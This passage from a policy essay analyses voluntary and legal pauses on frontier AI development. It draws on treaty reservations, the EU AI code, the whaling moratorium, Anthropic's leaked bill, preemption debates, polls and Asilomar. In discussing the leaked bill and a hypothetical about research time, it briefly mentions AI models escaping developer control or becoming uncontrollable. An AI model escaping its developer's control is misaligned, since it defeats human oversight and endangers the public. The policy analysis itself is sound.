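| Offer it something | The others can give it cheaply | More companies refuse, hoping for an offer |
| Exclude it from a benefit | The others control something it needs | It finds another source, or sues |
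| Bind it by law | A government is willing and has jurisdiction | The law comes late or demands too little |

The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI developers have less to withhold from a developer that refuses to sign. They could stop sharing reports of security flaws with it, but that would make its models easier to attack and endanger the public. Developers that jointly cut off a competitor also risk an antitrust suit. Governments can withhold more, such as public contracts or access to their markets.

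### Reservations in treaty law

For much of the early twentieth century, a state could usually join a treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice took a more flexible view of the Genocide Convention. It advised, by seven votes to five, that a state could join despite some objections if its reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) turned this into a general set of rules:

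- **Article 19:** A state may make a reservation when it signs or ratifies, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.
- **Article 20:** Other states may accept the reservation or object, and 12 months of silence normally counts as acceptance. Every party must accept it if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each agreed on the understanding that the whole text would apply to all. If the treaty sets up an organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept it.
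- **Article 21:** A reservation changes the duties between the reserving state and each state that accepts it, in both directions. A state that objects may still treat the rest of the treaty as in force between them.
- **Article 22:** A state may withdraw its reservation at any time, unless the treaty provides otherwise.
- **Article 23:** Reservations must be in writing, and a state that makes one at signature must confirm it when it ratifies.

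Normally no court decides what a treaty's object and purpose allow, which weakens these rules. Several states joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women on condition that it did not conflict with Islamic law. Other governments objected that this condition defeated the convention's purpose, but the reserving states remained parties.

Article 21 also depends on duties that two states owe each other. If one state limits the legal protection it gives another's diplomats, the other can do the same in return. A pause doesn't work like this, because a developer cannot resume training towards one rival and stay paused towards the rest.

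A consortium of developers could copy the purpose test but would need a stricter procedure. Suppose its agreement requires a 30-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, outside testing during the wait, and a standard form for reporting incidents. The agreement could state that its purpose is to prevent any signatory from building on an untested model. It would forbid reservations to the wait and the testing, and allow them elsewhere. One company might then reserve the right to use its own reporting form, which would not undermine the purpose. If another wanted to exempt models specialised in programming, the consortium should refuse, because those models are among the most likely to speed up AI research.

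The period for other companies to object would need to be short, perhaps 14 days, because several new models might appear in 12 months. A neutral panel could decide whether a disputed reservation was compatible with the agreement, and each reservation could expire after six months unless the panel renewed it. If three companies reserve against the same clause, the drafters have probably misjudged what the group agreed to. A reservation that makes a duty "subject to business needs" is worse, because nobody can tell what the company still has to do.

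### The EU's code and its separable chapters

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest case of partial signature among AI developers. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets legal duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, and the code describes one way to meet them. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on three drafts. The final text was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July.

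Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk.

More than two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer was. Google signed but complained publicly that parts of the code could slow European AI or expose trade secrets. Unlike a reservation, this complaint did not change what Google had accepted.

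xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission accepted this, and noted that xAI would have to show in some other way that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. He also cited European companies that had called for delaying the Act because they feared it would hold back businesses building on AI. The complaint about scope has some merit. For example, the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, while the code generally expects independent outside evaluators to take part. But developers could sign individual chapters, as xAI did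 with one, so an objection to outside evaluation does not explain why Meta also refused the other two.

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does. It must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If its models pose systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show compliance. The Commission told non-signatories to expect more requests for information and suggested that they compare their own measures with the code's.

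Partial signature was therefore fairly safe in this case, because the law still applied to xAI in the areas covered by the chapters it rejected. A purely voluntary agreement lacks that backing. If xAI had signed only one of the White House Accord's four layers, it would have had no duties under the other three. It also helped that the code's drafters put copyright and safety in separate chapters, so a dispute over copyright did not stop xAI from accepting the safety chapter. But if an agreement put the length of a pause in one chapter and the checks on it in another, companies would be tempted to sign only the first.

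### What changed in August 2026

The code's duties had little force at first. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply.

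The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One dealt with safety and security and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can face a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough.

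The Commission has not named the companies that received its formal requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was among them. In October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not establish a violation. But companies that had avoided informal contact were among the first to receive formal demands, roughly as the Commission had said non-signatories should expect.

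Signatories also have a small benefit that refusers lack, which is a task force where they discuss with the AI Office how to apply the code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the task force's fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered clauses that let a developer discount a risk because other models already pose it. The AI Office said that companies could rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This narrows the kind of competitor clause that several developers have in their own safety policies. A company outside the task force is subject to the regulator's reading of the rules, which its rivals have had a chance to influence.

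A hold-out can still avoid the European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 when it withheld a model that handled images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. The threat of losing the European market is also much less useful for stopping a training run in Texas than for getting a company to document a model it wants to sell in France.

### Forty years of objections to the whaling moratorium

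The whaling moratorium shows what can happen over decades when a group lets dissenters opt out. Under its 1946 convention, the International Whaling Commission can change its hunting rules by a three-quarters majority of votes cast, but a member that files an objection within 90 days is exempt. Unlike a reservation, which a state makes when it joins a treaty, this right applies to rules the group adopts later.

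On 23 July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Supporters had one vote more than they needed. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union then filed objections, though Peru soon withdrew. The other three objectors were killing most of the whales still hunted commercially.

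Japan agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, and it stopped commercial whaling in 1988. It continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research, killing well over 10,000 whales by 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exception. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, and Russia has kept the objection but has not resumed commercial whaling. Norway, which had also objected, stopped for several years but resumed in 1993, setting its own quotas.

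Iceland had not objected to the commercial whaling moratorium in time, so the moratorium bound it. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and later asked to return with a reservation to the moratorium. The members refused in 2001 but admitted it in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18. Many governments objected to the reservation. Most of them still treated the convention as in force between themselves and Iceland, but Italy, Mexico and New Zealand did not. Despite these objections, Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

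Japan tried to get the moratorium relaxed in 2018 and lost the vote 41 to 27. It left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Leaving also ended its right to hunt for research in the Antarctic, and its annual catch fell from about 600 whales to about 300.

Approximate annual catches, leaving out subsistence hunting by Indigenous peoples, show how much changed:

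| Period | Large whales killed per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | More than 60,000 |
| Early 1980s | 10,000–15,000 |
| Around 1990 | A few hundred |
| Mid-2000s | Nearly 2,000 |
| 2023 | About 800 |

Most of the long decline in whale catches came before the moratorium, as whales became scarce, the Commission cut quotas and demand for whale products fell. But catches dropped by more than nine-tenths in the decade after the vote and have never returned to near their earlier level. American pressure on Japan is part of the reason.

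The right to object made it easier to adopt a strict rule, since states that strongly opposed it could stay in the International Whaling Commission. Norway still belongs and reports its catches. But an exemption meant for a dispute in 1982 is still in force and has let Norway kill more than 10,000 whales. An AI agreement with a similar right should at least make objections expire, so that a developer has to defend its exemption again as the evidence changes. An exempt developer could also do much more damage than an exempt whaler. Norway mostly hunts minke whales, which are abundant, and its hunt does not prevent blue whales from recovering elsewhere, whereas a single uncontrolled AI model could cause harm everywhere.

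### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei's core argument for legislation is that even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A law also reassures companies that want to be careful. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill, SB 53, in 2025, it argued that without mandatory disclosure, developers could face growing pressure to weaken their own safety programmes to compete.

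A law creates a duty for every company it covers, but companies can break it, challenge it or lobby to change it, so Amodei goes too far in saying that a mandate would "ensure" universal compliance. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law aimed mainly at automated decisions in areas such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

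State laws on frontier models have made more progress. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called the country's strictest bill to date. These laws apply to Meta and xAI as well as to developers that support the laws. But they mostly require disclosure and oversight, and none imposes a general pause or a waiting period between models.

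### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have imposed testing and transparency requirements on hold-outs, but no limit on speed. The framework behind it applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Meta would almost certainly meet that test.

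Under the leaked bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the developer could choose and pay them.

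Safety advocates were unusually hostile to Anthropic's draft bill. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported for Semafor that a company known for promoting safety was now on the defensive. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft weaker because evaluators would need no licence and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would also have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

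Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. The US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the Pentagon had banned the company in February. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company the president disliked, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

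This concern is a stronger argument for quick review by a judge than for requiring Commerce to win in court before it can act. If a model is already escaping, even a fast hearing could come too late. A law could let an agency order the model stopped for a few days and require the agency to convince a court before extending the order.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He wrote that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into law. He defended the court's role but promised other changes, including work on how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the reply at length and welcomes one provision Cimino pointed to, which would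 let a court halt a model's use inside the company. Amodei's five principles of 30 November are much stronger than the leaked draft because they would let regulators block training and impose a wait. But they are an outline, and no bill containing them was public by early December.

### Whether federal rules should override state ones

Anthropic most clearly disowned the draft's preemption provisions, which would have let federal law override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. According to Hashim, the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, as thezvi reports. Under the draft, they might have lost that option.

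The company's history made this awkward. In 2025 it lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*), and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. After the leak, Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Amodei's call on 30 November for a federal minimum is closer to the June position. In a passage thezvi quotes, he also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm simply by complying with federal law.

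Industry groups make a reasonable case for a single rulebook. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a projection based on the group's own assumptions. The small-business argument also has little bearing on frontier rules that exempt small businesses.

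Hold-outs cannot escape a national law by moving to another state. But if that law overrides state laws and proves too weak, hold-outs only have to meet the weak standard until Congress acts again. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made this point about a proposed three-year preemption clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

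A federal minimum avoids that problem. On 19 November Trahan's office outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act in which state laws would stay in force if they protected people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law designed differently from the federal one was more protective, and companies would probably ask the courts to do so.

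Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto any bill they pass. According to Lau and colleagues' figures, overriding a veto would require the votes of at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 29 in the House, if every Democrat voted to override. A developer that refuses a voluntary pause in the next few months therefore has little reason to expect a federal law to impose one soon. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to train in China.

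### When a refusal is fatal

A refusal does more damage to an agreement when the hold-out has a larger share of frontier capability and when more of the other developers will sign only if the hold-out signs. Let *h* be the hold-out's share and *d* the combined share of developers that would leave because of its refusal, including any that would leave because others had left. The agreement then covers 1 − *h* − *d* of frontier capability. The refusal ruins the agreement if this falls below *m*, the smallest coverage that makes the agreement worth having.

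Take five developers with invented shares and conditions:

| Developer | Share of frontier capability | Will sign only if |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | B signs |
| B | 25% | E signs |
| C | 20% | – |
| D | 15% | – |
| E | 10% | – |

If D refuses, the agreement still covers 85 per cent. If E refuses, B leaves and then A does, which reduces coverage to 35 per cent. With *m* at 60 per cent, only E's refusal would make the agreement fail, although D is larger. The others should find out why B cares about E before they offer E anything. B might be content with a promise that it can resume training if E gets ahead.

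To find these links, each company can give a neutral party a confidential list of the rivals whose refusal would make it withdraw. Some will exaggerate their conditions to bargain for more, so the neutral party can ask for reasons, such as shared customers or a rival close behind in the same line of research.

Share is harder to measure, and it changes during a pause. For a short pause, it is more useful to ask how soon the hold-out would reach the point where the others stopped. A developer six months behind would get there in six months at its normal speed, or in three if AI help doubled that speed. The others could therefore pause for two months without it, but probably not for a year. This is less reassuring if the hold-out's current models are already dangerous, because it could then cause the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent even while it is behind.

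Brazil, South Korea and Spain stopped hunting whales even though the countries that objected to the moratorium took most of the catch, a large enough share to suggest that it would fail. Outside pressure also changed what Japan did. Competing AI developers have more reason than whaling countries to accept an agreement only if the others do, because a hold-out can take their customers as well as undo the benefit of their restraint.

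Meta's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown would probably not undermine a pause of a few weeks. A longer pause would be at risk if Meta stayed close to the frontier, or if Anthropic counted Meta among the "leading developers" whose restraint Anthropic requires. Anthropic could clarify whether Meta counts by naming those developers.

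## Winning acceptance from people who did not sign

Even if every leading developer signed a pause, most of the people it affected would have had no part in the decision. Subscribers would wait longer for better models. A start-up that builds products on those models might miss a deadline, or might gain time to catch up with larger rivals. Patients could wait longer for treatments that AI helps to discover, though everyone might be safer. People in other countries would share these drawbacks and benefits.

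These outsiders have no vote on the agreement, but they can weaken it. Users can switch to a developer that kept training, legislators can forbid the agreement or refuse to exempt it from competition law, and foreign governments can fund a competitor. People who share the companies' goal may still reject their methods. The four subscribers who sued in September wanted AI to slow down, but objected to companies arranging it among themselves.

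### Tests for a pause agreed by five companies

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf judged European institutions by two standards. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people who live under a decision had a say in it, and output legitimacy on whether the decision works for them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added a third standard, "throughput", which is the quality of the process between input and output. She assesses that process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

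In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed another set of standards for bodies that no world electorate can vote out. Such a body should respect basic human rights, do better than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and it should publish enough for outside critics to challenge its decisions.

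Suppose that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI agreed to stop training models above a set size for six months, and that each hired its own auditor. The standards would give roughly these results:

| Standard | How the pause would do |
|---|---|
| Input | Badly, since only executives, directors and perhaps staff took part |
| Throughput | Badly if the terms and audits stay private, better if outsiders can read them and object |
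| Output | Unknown at the start; it depends on how companies use the six months |
| Basic rights | Probably well |
| Better than the alternatives | Well while no law is available, worse once one is |
| Keeping to its own rules | Badly if a company renames its training run and carries on |
| Consent of democratic states | Badly unless governments can object |

Any approval is temporary because it depends on the alternatives. A private pact is easier to defend when the only other choice is no limit at all. It becomes much harder to defend if a legislature is ready to act, and even harder if the companies are lobbying to stop the law.

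A pact can also win acceptance from one group but not from another. For example, publishing the audits would help users judge whether the pause was real, but would do little to persuade a small developer that thought the limit was unfair.

### The charge that the leaders are protecting themselves

David Sacks made the best-known version of this charge on 13 September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without an antitrust exemption, a new approval process or evaluators to police their competitors. If they insisted on these first, he would conclude they wanted regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

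Rules can shut out rivals without mentioning them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. A yearly audit costing $20 million (an invented figure) would take 0.03 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $60 billion, but 20 per cent if it were $100 million. The article cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

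The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes another possible gain for developers, who are spending heavily to keep up with one another. A joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers the complaint about audit costs until a company grows past the threshold. His proposed waiting period would probably also hold back the leader most, because the developer with the strongest model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. The argument about spending is correct but is weak evidence of motive, since any joint pause would save its members money. Whether the members put the savings into safety work and gave the limit an end date would be better evidence.

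Sacks's alternative also has problems. He suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between competitors. He would also rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has chosen liability as well, with strict rules that start on 9 December. Liability works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. A catastrophe might cost far more than a developer is worth, and because the developer could lose only what it had, the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

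Sacks also wrote that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as a model for outside assessors, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", but his post gave no details. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This does not fully answer Sacks, because donors or personal ties can also influence an evaluator. Any evaluator in a joint pause could publish its funders, its staff's previous employers and any close relationships with people at the companies it assesses, so that critics and supporters could argue over the same facts.

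### Whether companies should set limits at all

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that every step in Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because a government requires it and can impose large fines.

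He also doubts that outsiders can stay independent while working beside people who earn far more. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, the capable ones will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who are invested in Anthropic. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging every developer a fee, using it to pay evaluators competitively, and temporarily barring them from joining a company they had assessed.

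Timothy Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks Trump is wrong to say no regulation is needed, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei's November call for mandatory evaluators addresses part of this, but not Karpf's complaint that companies are shaping the law. That complaint was reasonable, because Anthropic's leaked bill would have let developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

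The best defence of the companies is that they know the most about their unreleased models and can act within days, while a legislature may take a year. That justifies a short voluntary pause that a government can later change or end, but it is a much weaker argument for letting companies decide how long the limits last or how strict they become.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. By contrast, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. One newspaper's commentary does not establish the Chinese government's negotiating position, but it shows how the plan can look from China.

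The two complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of the plan. Slowing down would shrink the American lead, while the export restrictions that Amodei also supports would hold China back. Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that these parts make sense together only if the aim is to slow everyone outside the club. That is an overstatement, because a longer lead would also give American companies more time to slow down.

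But this gives Beijing little reason to accept, because a Chinese developer would have to respect a limit written by foreign rivals who had already reached it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a similar imbalance, because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and required the others to renounce them. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state eventually joined, though India refused and called the treaty discriminatory. Negotiators on AI could offer Chinese developers safety research, access to some models for testing, and an equal say over the limit.

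### The charge that the pace is still too fast

People who want AI development to stop have a different objection to pacing, that it may not give researchers enough time to learn how to control the models. Suppose models would become uncontrollable in two years at the current speed, and researchers need five (both figures are invented). Halving the speed would give them four years, which is too few. If they needed only three, the same slowdown would be enough.

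On these figures, a fixed waiting period does not solve the problem, but Amodei's plan to block training until safety catches up might, because the delay would last as long as the research took. The plan would require regulators to recognise when safety had caught up and to resist companies that claimed it had. Someone who doubts that regulators could do either has a consistent reason to want a full stop.

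Campaigners for a stop may also fear that a mild agreement would satisfy the public and make a stronger one less likely. The ozone treaties grew stronger, but only after evidence of the danger improved. Campaigners worry that for AI, the decisive evidence could be a catastrophe.

### What polls show about slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most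 Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The later figures include no "not sure" group, which may be why more people called the pace about right.

The gap between the parties differs from poll to poll. In a survey for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters and about half. Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, but differences in wording or sampling could also explain why the results differ.

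A YouGov poll for CBS News on what to do about the pace of AI is more relevant to a pause. It surveyed 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. An American pause that let China catch up would therefore give many of the same people the slowdown they wanted, but conflict with their wish to stay ahead of China.

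Support for a pause depends partly on the condition attached to it. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves more caution than Pew's. The survey's respondents ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Respondents to the CBS poll also tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly alone, but wanted them to share the job with government.

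These polls show public support for slower development, but they cover only Americans, and none measured support for a pause that five companies designed.

### Whether a fair process wins over the losers

In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), the psychologist Tom Tyler tested whether people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process is fair. He surveyed 502 people around San Francisco by telephone about an imaginary committee of Congress that was considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. Some heard that the committee represented all points of view, and others heard that most members were on one side. In the scenario, the committee either held hearings where everyone could speak or met behind closed doors, then recommended either ending or allowing the aid.

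Balanced membership and open hearings each made people more willing to vote for a politician who supported the committee's decision. But agreeing with the decision mattered far more, accounting for about eight times as much of the variation in people's answers as open hearings and twelve times as much as balanced membership. A second experiment, about job training for Black Americans, gave a similar result with smaller gaps.

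Tyler also asked the people in the second sample about the real Congress. Those who thought it made decisions neutrally felt more obliged to obey federal law, but whether they thought its decisions favoured them made no significant difference. A fair process may therefore increase long-term obedience to an institution more than it increases acceptance of a single decision. This part was an ordinary survey, though, and people who already respected Congress may have been inclined to call it neutral.

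Swedish political scientists later carried out 27 experiments, mainly with high-school students. In some of them, each class received about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The researchers varied the decision process, for instance by letting students vote directly or leaving the choice to others. Students then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. Getting the outcome they wanted affected acceptance about twice as much as the process did.

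In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got what they wanted also rated the process as fairer. This helps explain why surveys can overstate the effect of procedure. People who accept a decision often say it was fair, but they think so partly because they won. The researchers repeated the test with 1,001 Swedish adults and a real controversy, local bans on begging. The outcome again had a large effect, while the choice between a referendum and a council vote had a small one that was not statistically significant.

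Sveinung Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) also found, in two survey experiments, that people considered a decision much more acceptable if it went their way. But Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien's *Process vs. Outcome?* (2020) argues that processes should be compared with each other rather than with outcomes. Across its 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants rated a process that involved citizens as fairer than one that left the decision to representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. This doesn't contradict the Swedish results, because a fairness rating is easier to raise than willingness to comply.

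This suggests that consulting opponents of a pause will win over some whose objections are mild, but few who expect to lose a lot. A start-up that a cap would put out of business will care more about an exemption than about a chance to speak. Drafters should therefore use consultation to find terms they can change, and should not expect it to win consent on its own.

Robert MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, also warns that authorities can use people's attachment to fair procedures to manipulate them. If developers held hearings after settling every term, the hearings might calm the public without giving it any influence. More people would then accept the pause, but it would be no more deserving of acceptance.

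### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board

Biologists tried a voluntary pause after they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Scientists appear to have kept to the pause, although nobody could force them to.

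About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The meeting recommended safeguards matched to each experiment's estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. It also advised against some of the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

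Few participants voted against the final statement, but the dissenters included prominent scientists. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. Joshua Lederberg feared that temporary advice would become rigid rules. The organisers had pressed for agreement partly because they expected the government to impose something worse otherwise.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that covered only the work it paid for, so private companies could ignore them. Senator Edward Kennedy had already complained that scientists alone had decided to start and end the moratorium, though they were making public policy. Karpf makes much the same complaint about AI companies.

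Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that needed fairly strict containment. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed it. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, the first on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, and later extended it.

The city manager appointed a review board of local residents, including a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor, but no molecular biologist. For more than four months, its members heard from both sides and had scientists question one another in front of them. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH required. The rules would cover privately funded research too, and would require laboratories to monitor workers' health and check that their bacteria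 were the intended strain. The council turned the recommendations into a city ordinance the following month.

Hubbard and Wald did not get the ban they wanted, but the hearings changed the safeguards and closed a gap in the federal guidelines. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology continued their research under the ordinance. Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology, though the board can take only some of the credit because the universities would have attracted companies anyway. The episode shows that residents with no training in the field could reach a detailed decision within a few months.

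The biologists' pause was easier to accept than an AI pause would be. It lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and came before companies had much money at stake. The feared epidemics never occurred, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. If a dangerous organism had escaped, people would probably remember Asilomar as a failure, even if its procedures had been fair.

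### Comparing the remedies

Developers and governments could bring outsiders into a pause in at least four ways:

| Remedy | Whose complaint it answers best | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
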